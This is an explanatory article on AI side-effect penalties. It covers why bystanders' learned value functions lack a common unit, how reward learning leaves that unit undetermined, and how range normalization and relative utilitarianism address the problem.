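# Putting Bystanders' Learned Value Functions on a Common Scale in AI Side-Effect Penalties

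## Penalties for harming bystanders, and why they need a common unit

A side-effect penalty is a term in an AI agent's reward that lowers the agent's score when it does damage while completing its task. Such penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, according to a rule the designer has written. Designers tend to write that rule with the task in mind and leave out nearly everything else. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room, for example, loses nothing by breaking a vase along the way unless the rule penalizes it.

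Some side-effect penalties reduce an agent's reward when it leaves bystanders worse off. Bystanders are the people and other agents affected by its actions. Computing such a penalty requires measuring each bystander's loss and combining the losses. The measurements usually come from value functions that the agent has learned, one for each bystander, and each value function has its own unit. Adding one bystander's loss to another's can then be like adding a price in yen to a price in pounds.

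### States, rewards and values

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether the fridge is open, and how much milk is left. An action moves the environment from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance, and each move comes with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state for a person is the total future reward they can expect from that state under the policy they follow, and the value function V gives that number for every state. Later rewards usually count for a little less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

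A cook gets a reward of −1 for every step and needs six steps to make dinner in a tidy kitchen. Without discounting, the tidy kitchen has a value of −6 for her. If someone has put the salt on a shelf she can barely reach, she needs a seventh step and the value is −7. The one-point difference measures how much the misplaced salt harms her.

### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a general form that later work has kept. At each step the agent receives

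r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. The designer picks β so that the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking straight through a vase instead of around it, but not the large gain from making an omelette, which no agent can do without breaking eggs.

A side-effect penalty compares the outcome of the agent's action with a baseline state, which is hard to choose. If the baseline is the starting state and the world changes by itself, the agent is penalized for changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the starting state as its baseline takes the dish off the belt. Comparing with what would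 have happened had the agent done nothing since the start removes that incentive but creates another. An agent that has earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt now puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In 2018 they proposed comparing each step with doing nothing at that step only, plus a forecast of delayed effects.

Two years later, a team with most of the same members took the opposite view. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the step-by-step comparison, the agent is penalized for the vase once, when it opens the door, and then has no reason to close it. They recommend comparing instead with what would have happened if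 the agent had done nothing from the start. The choice of baseline matters because losses are measured relative to it.

For a bystander i, the loss is how far the person's value falls below its baseline value, and zero if it does not fall:

Lᵢ = max(0, Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(outcome))

Under the sum rule, the penalty is the total of these losses. Under the maximin rule, it is the largest loss to any one bystander. The sum rule belongs to a family that Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures, which add up differences in value over several sources of value, each multiplied by a weight w, "a weighting or normalizing factor". In their own measures, every source has the same weight, and the sources are states that the agent could reach or goals that it could pursue. When the sources are different people, equal weights assume that their values are already in the same unit, so any correction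 for units has to go into w. The maximin rule falls outside the family because it uses only one loss, but it needs the same correction to identify which loss is the largest.

### Reading losses from other people's value functions

The step from the agent's own prospects to other people's came in 2021. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, consider an agent that acts alone until it reaches a final state, after which others come and act in whatever world it has left behind. The others follow fixed policies and learn nothing. The agent does not know for certain what they want, so it holds a finite set of possible value functions with a probability P(V) for each. At every step before the last it receives α₁ · r₁, its own task reward times a constant. On reaching a final state s′ it receives

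α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F sums up how good s′ is for the others. The constants α₁ and α₂ are caring coefficients, the weights that the designer puts on the agent's own reward and on other people's value. With α₂ at zero the agent is indifferent to everyone else.

They propose several versions of F:

| Form | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among value functions with non-zero probability |
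| Capped at the baseline | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), with s₀ the starting state |

The three forms lead to different behavior in an experiment where six agents enter a grid from different points, each wanting to play with a doll, and the agent in training has to decide where to leave it. Under the expected-value form, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case form, it leaves the doll where the farthest of them has as short a walk as possible. Under the capped form, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for agent 6 and the agent in training gets no credit for making anyone better off.

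The capped form is equivalent to a penalty on losses, because the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀) equals V(s₀) minus the loss, and V(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. So an agent choosing among final states under the capped form minimizes a probability-weighted sum of losses relative to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues had derived the same minimum of two values in 2020 for deterministic environments, but their values were for the agent's own future tasks. Every task gave a reward of exactly 1 on completion, so those values already shared a unit.

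The AAMAS conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) added a kitchen experiment that shows the benefit of giving up that convenience. In the experiment, cooking contaminates the surfaces with peanut, and the next cook has a peanut allergy. An agent that considered only its own future prospects spent one extra step on cleaning, which would have been enough for itself but left the next cook unable to cook. An agent that used the next cook's value function spent two steps on disinfecting, and the next cook lost nothing.

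The designer can also treat people separately by giving each person i a coefficient αᵢ. F then becomes the sum of αᵢ · Vᵢ(s′), with Vᵢ averaged over the value functions the agent thinks person i might have. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, three agents are heading for an exit and lose one point per step. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the owner's coefficient is 0, the agent in training tramples the flowers. If it is 1, the agent walks around them, but preventing another trampling is worth only 20 points to it, less than the 50 points it would lose by building a fence. If the coefficient is 10, preventing a trampling is worth 200 points, so the agent builds the fence, which keeps the third agent out as well.

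Their worst-off form replaces the sum with a minimum, the lowest αᵢ · Vᵢ(s′) over all persons, following the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Unlike the maximin rule on losses, it compares how well off people are in the final state, not how far they have fallen. Someone who was already badly off can therefore determine its value even if the agent never affects them. The effect of the coefficients also depends on the sign of the values. If a person's values are negative, as in a world where every step loses a point, a larger coefficient lowers the product and makes that person more likely to determine the minimum. If the values are positive, a larger coefficient raises the product and makes the person the designer meant to favor less likely to determine the minimum. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen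 and colleagues, 2024) suggests a softer alternative, the generalized Gini function, which also has to rank people by their values because it gives larger coefficients to those with lower expected returns.

### The limitation that the inventors list

Alamdari and colleagues end both the 2021 preprint and the 2022 conference paper by acknowledging that different agents may gain rewards "at very different scales", which they call a classic philosophical problem. They say one might try to normalize the values by setting the caring coefficients, but that appropriate coefficients may be difficult to find, and they do not pursue the problem further.

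The experiments by Alamdari and colleagues did not have to address the choice of unit, because every agent in these grid worlds loses one point per step, with few exceptions. But one experiment, in which two agents need the same key, shows how much the unit matters. If the agent in training keeps the key, it ends with −24 points and the other agent with −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90. Alamdari and colleagues calculated by hand that the first agent begins to return the key when its coefficient on the second passes 0.011, and lets the second go first when the coefficient passes 1. If the second agent's rewards were all divided by 100, its situation and behavior would not change, but the thresholds would rise to about 1.1 and 100. With a coefficient of 0.5, the first agent would therefore return the key under the original scale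 and keep it under the new one.

The coefficient both converts units and expresses how much the designer cares about the bystander, and only the product of coefficient and value enters the agent's reward. A designer who does not know the unit therefore cannot tell whether a coefficient of 10 gives the bystander a lot of weight or almost none.

A penalty can avoid the problem of comparing people's value functions by not using their goals at all. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure a bystander's empowerment, roughly the amount of information that the bystander's actions carry about what happens next, and compare it with what it would have been under a reference assistant. They trained assistants to raise one user's empowerment in randomly generated grid worlds and found that the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96% of the worlds, depending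 on the conditions. Empowerment has the same unit for everyone because it measures information, but it is a poor guide to what a person minds losing. Alamdari and colleagues (2022) had already worried that it might respond to features of the world that nobody wants to control. A designer who wants the penalty to reflect what people care about therefore still needs value functions.

### Three bystanders

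Suppose an agent has learned a value function for each of three people, Ana, Ben and Cara, and is considering an action that affects all of them. A reference set of 100 equally weighted states gives an idea of the values each person's function typically assigns. The set excludes the baseline state and the action's outcome.

| | Value at baseline | Value after the action | Loss | Values over the 100 reference states |
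|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 20 | 20 | evenly spaced from 0 to 1,000 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 in half of them, 0 in the other half |
| Cara | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 in 99 of them, −50 in one |

The raw losses add up to 30.3. Ana's loss accounts for about 66% of that, Cara's about 33% and Ben's 1%. Under the maximin rule the penalty is 20, all of it from Ana's loss. Ben's loss hardly affects the penalty either way, and only because his numbers are small.

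Ben's values could just as well have been large numbers. His best choice in any situation is the one with the highest expected value for him. Multiplying all his values by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change how his options rank, even when their outcomes are uncertain. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, make this their main objection to adding up people's rewards. Doubling one person's rewards may change which policy has the highest total, but it does not change which policy is best for that person. They therefore use voting methods instead of sums, because voting methods use only the order of each person's preferences.

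Multiplying Ben's values by 1,000 turns his loss from 0.3 into 300, which is 91% of the new total of 330. Rescaling can also change what the agent does. Suppose the action earns a task reward of 25 and the penalty has a weight of 1. With the values in the table, the penalty of 30.3 exceeds the reward, so the agent doesn't act. Halving Ana's values wouldn't change any of her choices, but the losses would become 10, 0.3 and 10. The penalty would fall to 20.3, and the agent would act.

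Adding a constant to a bystander's values does less harm. It cancels out of a loss because it raises the baseline and outcome values by the same amount, but it does not cancel when the reward depends on the values themselves. With equal coefficients, the 2021 worst-off form identifies Ben as the worst-off person after the action, since his value is 0.7, Ana's is 20 and Cara's is 40. Adding 100 to all of Ben's values makes Ana the worst-off person instead. Even the expected-value form is not entirely safe, because its extra term arrives only when the agent finishes. If a large enough constant is subtracted from a bystander's values, an agent that discounts the future does better by never finishing.

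A value function thus has an arbitrary unit (how large one point is) and an arbitrary zero point (what counts as nothing), and a penalty on losses depends on the unit. Economists have the same difficulty with utility. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define several people's utilities as comparable exactly when they are expressed in a common unit. The agent cannot know that Ana's, Ben's and Cara's values share a unit, because it learned them from the three people's behavior, and Ana would behave the same way if her values were halved.

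## Why learning from behavior leaves the unit open

An agent can observe a bystander's behavior but not the bystander's rewards, so it looks for rewards that would explain the behavior. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the ordinary problem, which is to find a good policy for a given reward function. Once it has a reward function, the agent can compute the bystander's value in any state, and from that the loss.

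Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they call degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that it always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns a reward. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested favoring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the largest margin. Doubling all the rewards doubles that margin, so the search has an answer only if the programmer caps the size of a reward, and the cap sets the unit.

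Early uses of inverse reinforcement learning did not need to settle the unit. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) could not guarantee that their algorithms recover an expert's true reward function, but they showed that the resulting policy performs about as well as the expert's when measured by that unknown reward. Imitating Ana only requires knowing which actions she would take, whereas penalizing harm to Ana and Ben requires knowing how much each of them loses, in a unit that both share.

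### Rewards that fit the same behavior

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that, besides a change of unit, a less obvious change called potential shaping also leaves the optimal policy as it was. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except at the start. The value of each state s, and of every action available there, therefore changes by −Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. They also proved that any other kind of change can change which policy is optimal in some environment.

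Potential shaping is a worse problem for a side-effect penalty than the undetermined unit, because it can change the values of different states by different amounts. The cook's value was −6 in the tidy kitchen and −7 with the salt on a high shelf. Suppose a second cook has the same rewards, shaped by a potential Φ that is −1 in every state where the salt is on the high shelf and 0 everywhere else. Her reward is 0 for taking the salt down, −2 for putting it up there, and still −1 for every other step. She makes the same choices as the first cook in every state, but her value is −6 in both kitchens, so her loss from the misplaced salt is zero.

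Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how far the problem goes. They model a person who usually takes the better action and sometimes a worse one, with a known number λ for how random the choices are. Write π(a|s) for how often the person takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) for the chance that the action leads to s′. Then pick any value function v whatsoever. Exactly one reward function both produces the observed behavior and has v as its value function:

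f(s, a) = λ · ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · v(s′)

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and four actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The observed action frequencies supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four frequencies in each state must add up to 1. The missing 100 are the values of the states, which the penalty needs. From Ana's behavior in one fixed environment alone, the agent cannot tell whether her loss is 20, 0 or 2,000. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where behavior still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and any change in situations that the person never reaches.

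An agent can narrow down a person's reward function by assuming more or by observing more. If it assumes that every step lowers the cook's reward by the same amount, it can rule out the possibility that taking down the salt doesn't lower it at all. It can also watch the same person in two sufficiently different environments, such as home and work, or under two different discount factors. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the reward up to an added constant, provided the person wants the same things in both settings. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for this and notes that watching policies can never remove the constant. In an environment without an end, the constant cancels out when the agent calculates a loss.

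This procedure determines the unit, however, only because Cao and colleagues supply λ. They contrast their result with earlier work by Amin and colleagues, who also observed a person in several well-chosen environments but did not model choice as random, and could recover the reward only up to a shift and a scale.

An agent can learn more by asking questions than by watching. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogs what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the data are unlimited. The table gives the main cases but omits rewards for events that never happen and how a reward is divided among an action's chance outcomes. "Restricted shaping" means potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state.

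| Data | What stays open in the reward |
|---|---|
| The person's optimal actions | The unit, shaping, and any other change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions with random errors of a known kind and size | Shaping |
| Error-free rankings of whole courses of events | At least the unit and restricted shaping |
| Choices between lotteries over courses of events | The unit and restricted shaping |
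| Rankings with random errors of a known kind and size | Restricted shaping |

Restricted shaping shifts the values of all starting states by the same amount. So the agent can learn the loss up to the unit if it can ask a bystander to choose between lotteries over whole courses of events, some beginning at the baseline and some at the outcome of its action. Such choices do not determine the unit, which is fixed only in the rows of the table where the agent already knows how random the bystander's choices are.

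The part the table leaves aside can also matter. Suppose an action has two possible results. By watching how often a person takes it, we can learn only the average reward over the two, weighted by their chances. If an AI agent then changes the chances, for example by mending a gate that sometimes blew open, the old average no longer determines the new one. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward learned under one set of chances can be essentially unconstrained wherever the chances differ. Their theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the result of an action, which seems realistic, since people usually care whether a gate blows open.

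### Choice noise as a hidden unit

It looks odd that a person who makes mistakes should be easier to measure than one who makes none. The reason is that mistakes are more frequent when the options are close, so their frequency carries information about the size of the difference. The usual model assumes that a person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a|s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

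where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the person can expect after taking action a in s. The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best action almost every time. It is the inverse of the λ used by Cao and colleagues and has nothing to do with the penalty weight, which happens to share its letter.

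For two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

ln(P₁ / P₂) = β · (Q₁ − Q₂)

The left side is the log-odds, which the agent can estimate by counting choices. The right side contains β and the difference in Q only as a product. Multiplying all of a person's Q-values by 10 and dividing β by 10 therefore leaves every choice probability the same. However many choices the agent observes, it can't tell whether a person has a lot at stake and chooses carelessly or has little at stake and chooses carefully.

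Suppose two people face the same choice, and each would lose one point by picking the worse option. A careful person picks the better option 88% of the time, while a hasty one, perhaps because of tiredness or a badly lit screen, does so 62% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 for the careful person and ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 for the hasty one. An agent that sets β to 1 for both treats these numbers as their stakes, so it estimates that the careful person has about four times as much to lose. If its action then deprives both people of the better option, the careful person accounts for 80% of the penalty under the sum rule and all of it under the maximin rule.

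The distortion has no upper limit. Someone who picks the better option 99% of the time has log-odds of 4.6, and someone who does so 99.9% of the time has log-odds of 6.9. For a person who never errs in the data, the best-fitting stake is infinite, so the estimate depends on the method the programmer used to keep it finite.

If β = 1 for Ana, Ben and Cara, their learned values imply that Ben, who loses 0.3, would choose the baseline over the outcome 57% of the time. Cara, who loses 10, would choose the outcome about once in 22,000 tries, and Ana, who loses 20, about once in 485 million. Nobody is that reliable, so a single β probably does not describe Ana's choices over the whole range of her values. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the extra information in noisy choices depends on the exact form of the noise, and that people's choices rarely follow the formula perfectly.

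Researchers nevertheless often fix λ without comment. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of maximum-entropy algorithms in effect sets λ to 1 and treats the person as considering only the immediate reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train language models, relies on the same convention. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit one reward model to everybody's answers. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) studied how this method performs when people disagree. Their model gives every user random noise of the same size, so users with stronger preferences are by definition more consistent. They take the average of the users' utilities as the target and show that the single reward model does not recover it.

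In one of their examples, some users prefer option 1 by one point and the rest prefer the alternative by M points. If 70% of users are in the first group and M is 10, option 1 is worse by 2.3 points on average. But the majority picks option 1 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so option 1 wins 51% of all comparisons and the pooled model ranks it higher. More generally, for linear utilities and normally distributed comparisons, the pooled fit weights each user by the variance of that user's choices. Someone who picks one option 88% of the time has a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11, against 0.24 for the hasty person, who picks it 62% of the time. On such pairs, the hasty person's utilities get more than twice the weight.

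Aouad and colleagues treat this as an injustice to people with strong preferences, and under their assumption it is one. But if the 30% in the example are instead just more careful choosers, with one point at stake like everyone else, then option 1 is better on average and the pooled fit gets the right answer. The choices are the same in both cases. The paper allows for both explanations when it describes consistent users as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)".

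The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the usual fitting criterion with one that counts only which option wins each comparison. If individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, it ranks options as the average user would. In tests on simulated users modeled on real people, it cut the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and the rate at which the two disagreed from 12% to 8%. This helps in choosing between two answers, but for linear utilities the method recovers only the direction of the average preference, not its size. A penalty needs the size of each person's preferences separately.

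### Horizon

The discount factor γ also affects the size of a value. Someone who receives one point per step forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The same rewards therefore look a tenth as important for a person with the lower γ. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows γ, so a designer who follows them has to supply it.

This would be easy to repair if a longer horizon simply multiplied all of a person's values by a constant, but it doesn't. Consider an action that costs a bystander 0.1 points at every future step, and another that costs 5 points once, immediately:

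| | Loss at γ = 0.9 | Loss at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points per step, forever | 1 | 10 |
| 5 points once | 5 | 5 |

The single loss is five times as bad as the lasting loss with the shorter horizon, but only half as bad with the longer one. No normalizer can therefore make both losses agree across the two horizons. For example, dividing the second column by 10 makes the lasting losses agree but leaves the single losses at 5 and 0.5.

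Some of the difference may also be real. A resident who will use the kitchen for years loses more from a permanently broken stove than a guest who leaves on Sunday, and a penalty should reflect that. A difference in horizons is a problem when it arises only because the designer learned the two people's values from different data sets with different default settings.

### When a convention stops being harmless

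Setting β to 1 is harmless as long as the agent only has to predict what one person will do. Economists have long done the same, and *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a test for when it is safe. Some settings of the unknowns are equivalent under the model, and a normalization picks one from each group of equivalent settings. A quantity computed afterwards is meaningful only if it would be the same for every setting in the group. Otherwise, its value depends on which setting the normalization picked.

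Ana's choice probabilities pass the test because they are the same for every pairing of β and Q with the same product. Her loss fails because it doubles when her Q-values double. The share of the penalty that comes from Ana also fails, because the agent can rescale her values without rescaling Ben's. Gao cites similar earlier findings from models of choice over time, where fixing the scale is no longer harmless once the calculation uses value functions.

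Percentages also depend on the zero point. Warming from 1 °C to 11 °C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. A bystander's loss expressed as a percentage of that person's value is just as arbitrary unless something other than convention fixes the zero.

In the garden example from Alamdari and colleagues, the agent built the 50-point fence at a caring coefficient of 10 but not at 1. Dividing all the neighbor's rewards by 10 does not change her choices, but she then loses 2 points instead of 20 when the garden is trampled. At a coefficient of 10, the agent now walks around the garden and builds no fence, as it did with the original rewards and a coefficient of 1. Including the detour that the fence forces on the third agent, the coefficient at which the fence becomes worthwhile rises from slightly above 2.5 to slightly above 25.

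Noise in the neighbor's choices can have the same effect even if no one rescales anything. Suppose the agent learns her rewards with β set to 1 and uses a coefficient of 5. If she chooses like the careful person above and the agent estimates her loss at 20 points, preventing it counts for 100 and the agent builds the fence. If she minds trampling just as much but chooses hastily, the agent estimates her loss at only about 4.9 points, so preventing it counts for about 25 and the agent doesn't build the fence.

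### Projecting the agent's own rewards onto others

An agent can avoid all this by not learning the bystander's rewards. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the agent uses its own value estimates in place of the other's. At each step it constructs an imaginary state in which the two have swapped places and looks up how good that state would be for itself. It then learns a second set of values that averages this estimate with its own prospects, using a selfishness weight. With a weight of 1 the agent ignores the other, and with a weight of 0 it pursues only what it takes to be the other's reward.

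The method was tested in two small grid worlds. In one, a robot earned a point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps, while a cat wandered at random. Either could harm the other in a collision, depending on where each stood. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. Because a harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot, these robots also survived for less time and learned more slowly. They eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

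In the other world, a robot and a human collected nine batteries, with the first worth 1.0 to its collector, the second 0.9, and so on. Selfish robots hoarded the batteries. The split was most even when the selfishness weight was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer than the human.

The unit problem disappears here because there is only one value function and so only one unit. But the method assumes an interpersonal comparison, that whatever is worth a point to the robot is worth a point to whoever takes its place. This is true by construction in the battery world, where the same schedule of diminishing returns applies to both. For the cat, the assumption means that losing the rest of its life in the room is as bad as the robot going out of operation, measured in robot steps.

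This may be nearly right between two machines of the same model, and it may be a tolerable first guess about physical injury across many kinds of agent. It fails when tastes differ. Bussmann and colleagues give the examples of two people who disagree over whether a food is delicious or disgusting, and of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which a cat would not enjoy. The method also assumes that the agent has had relevant experiences. A robot that has never lost anything it valued would estimate a bystander's loss of a garden at about zero.

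They suggest that an agent might behave better if it treated others as those others would want to be treated, and that it could do this by combining their method with inverse reinforcement learning. Ana's values would then reflect her own tastes, but each person would again have a separate value function, and Ana's choices would not determine the unit of hers.

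## Range normalization: dividing by the gap between best and worst

Dividing a loss by another quantity in the same unit makes the unit cancel. Range normalization divides it by the gap between the person's best and worst values over a reference set S:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / (max Vᵢ(s) − min Vᵢ(s)), where s runs over the states in S

If someone multiplies all of Ben's values by 1,000, his loss and his range both grow a thousandfold, and the quotient stays the same.

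To normalize the bystanders' losses, the agent needs only the value functions it has already learned. It evaluates Vᵢ in every state of S and subtracts the lowest value from the highest to get the range, then divides bystander i's loss by that range. After doing this for every bystander, it either sums the normalized losses or takes the largest. The designer should fix the ranges before the agent starts training on the penalty, because otherwise the same harm can be penalized more at one time than at another.

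| | Loss | Worst and best value | Range | Normalized loss | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 71% |
| Cara | 10 | −50 and 50 | 100 | 0.1 | 24% |

The penalty is 0.42 under the sum rule and 0.3 under the maximin rule. Ben's loss, which made up 1% of the raw total, now accounts for most of the penalty. Halving Ana's values made the agent act when the losses were raw, but it no longer has any effect. The penalty weight needs a new value, though. With a task reward of 25, the agent refrains from acting under the sum rule only if the weight is above about 60. The weight is now the number of points of task reward the designer would give up to keep one bystander from falling all the way from best to worst.

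Range normalization also removes one distortion that comes from noisy choices. If a person is equally hasty in every choice, the agent underestimates all of that person's values and their range by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the division. The effects of potential shaping and differences in horizon don't cancel, because they change some of a person's values more than others.

### How the shape of a value function determines its weight

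The range depends only on the best and worst of the 100 reference states. Two reference states picked at random differ on average by half of the range for Ben, a third for Ana and 2% for Cara. So after normalization, a random change in the world counts about 25 times as much for Ben as for Cara. Someone whose value function has only two levels counts for more, because any change that affects him moves him across his whole range. A rare extreme outcome makes a person count for less, because it widens the range by which the agent divides ordinary losses. If Cara's one bad state had a value of −950 instead of −50, her loss of 10 would count as 0.01 instead of 0.1.

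Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give the normalized numbers a meaning that each person could check against their own choices. Suppose a person likes an outcome exactly as much as a lottery between their best and worst outcomes. The outcome's normalized value is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Ben's loss of 0.3 is therefore as bad for him as a 30-percentage-point drop in his chance of getting his best outcome instead of his worst. Ana's loss is equivalent to a 2-point drop and Cara's to a 10-point drop. Karni and Weymark also claim that a 30-point drop is equally bad for any two people, which they present as a normative judgment. They accept that this means treating people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

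A person's attitude to risk also changes the shape of their normalized value function. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, object that cautious people get more weight in some situations and less in others as a result, for no good reason. Suppose two people can each consume x units, from 0 to 100. The risk-neutral person has a normalized value of x/100, and the cautious person has √x/10. A fall from 16 units to 9 counts as 0.07 for the neutral person and 0.1 for the cautious one. A fall from 81 to 64 counts as 0.17 for the neutral person and still 0.1 for the cautious one. Where the order reverses depends on the exact curve.

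Fleurbaey and Zuber also point out that when income has no upper limit, there is no best outcome and so no range. A value function still has a range if rewards are bounded and the person discounts the future, since no value can then exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ.

### The zero-one rule and Sen's objection

Economists call this method the zero-one rule, because it sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber found the literature vague about its origin. Kenneth Arrow credited it in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. In 1957, Luce and Raiffa objected with the example of a rich person and a poor person who each face a gamble over one dollar. If the scale covers only that gamble, the rule treats winning the dollar as equally important to both. But Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the rule was the only way to compare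 the strength of people's preferences.

Amartya Sen's objection of 1970 was that the rule's symmetry doesn't make it uniquely fair, since other rules are just as symmetrical. One could set each person's worst outcome to 0 and the sum over all outcomes to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, note that this amounts to dividing by the gap between the mean and the worst value, provided everyone's function covers the same number of outcomes. They also quote the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, who asked why one should not use the gap between the best value and the mean. For the three bystanders, the choice matters a great deal:

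| Normalizer | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean minus worst | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Best minus mean | 0.04 | 0.6 | 10 |

Cara's mean is 49, only one point below her best, so Sepielli's variant gives her 94% of the summed penalty.

MacAskill and colleagues reject both alternatives because they treat mirror images differently. Suppose Cara's values are flipped, so that she has −50 in 99 states and 50 in one. A loss of 10 then counts as 0.1 instead of 10 if we divide by the best value minus the mean, and as 10 instead of 0.1 if we divide by the mean minus the worst. Dividing by the range gives 0.1 before and after the flip. Sen was right that symmetry alone doesn't single out the zero-one rule, but the rule passes this mirror-image test and his own example fails it.

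### Relative utilitarianism

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that a set of axioms close to Arrow's does, by requiring that each person's utility be scaled to run from 0 to 1 and then added with equal weights.

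Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Society's ranking should be complete and consistent, it should respect unanimous preferences, and no individual should dictate it. Another condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's choice between x and y to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken mainly this condition, by allowing the strength of people's preferences to matter. That strength is measured by comparing x and y with other outcomes.

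An example by Pearce, which Peitler and Schlag (2024) retell in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, shows why one might want to drop this demand. Under x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies a terrible death. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the other four dies, the extra toy is a tiny part of each of their ranges, while the fifth child has far more at stake. If it covers only x and y, every child's stake is 1 and x wins by four to one.

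Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe how the axioms of Dhillon and Mertens work and simplify them. The original list includes:

- Anonymity: society's ranking depends on which preferences people have, not on who has them.
- Weak monotonicity: roughly, if a person comes to favor an option, society's ranking should move in the same direction.
- Continuity: the ranking should not jump when preferences change slightly. The axiom takes an intricate form, because no rule can satisfy the simple version together with anonymity and respect for unanimity.
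- Independence of redundant alternatives: an alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for every person. Changing how people value a redundant alternative, so long as it stays redundant, should not affect how society ranks the rest.

Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others have the same preferences. Börgers and Choo use an example of this to refute Dhillon and Mertens's claim that monotonicity makes each person's weight depend on that person's preferences alone. In their own version, Börgers and Choo assume directly that the trade-off between two people depends only on those two. The redundancy axiom goes further and prevents society from giving someone less weight because it disapproves of their tastes.

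These results support a common scale for summing values, but the side-effect penalty sums only losses. An action that makes Ana better off and affects nobody else gets the same penalty as doing nothing, although the action is better under relative utilitarianism. The axioms can therefore justify the choice of unit without justifying a penalty that ignores gains.

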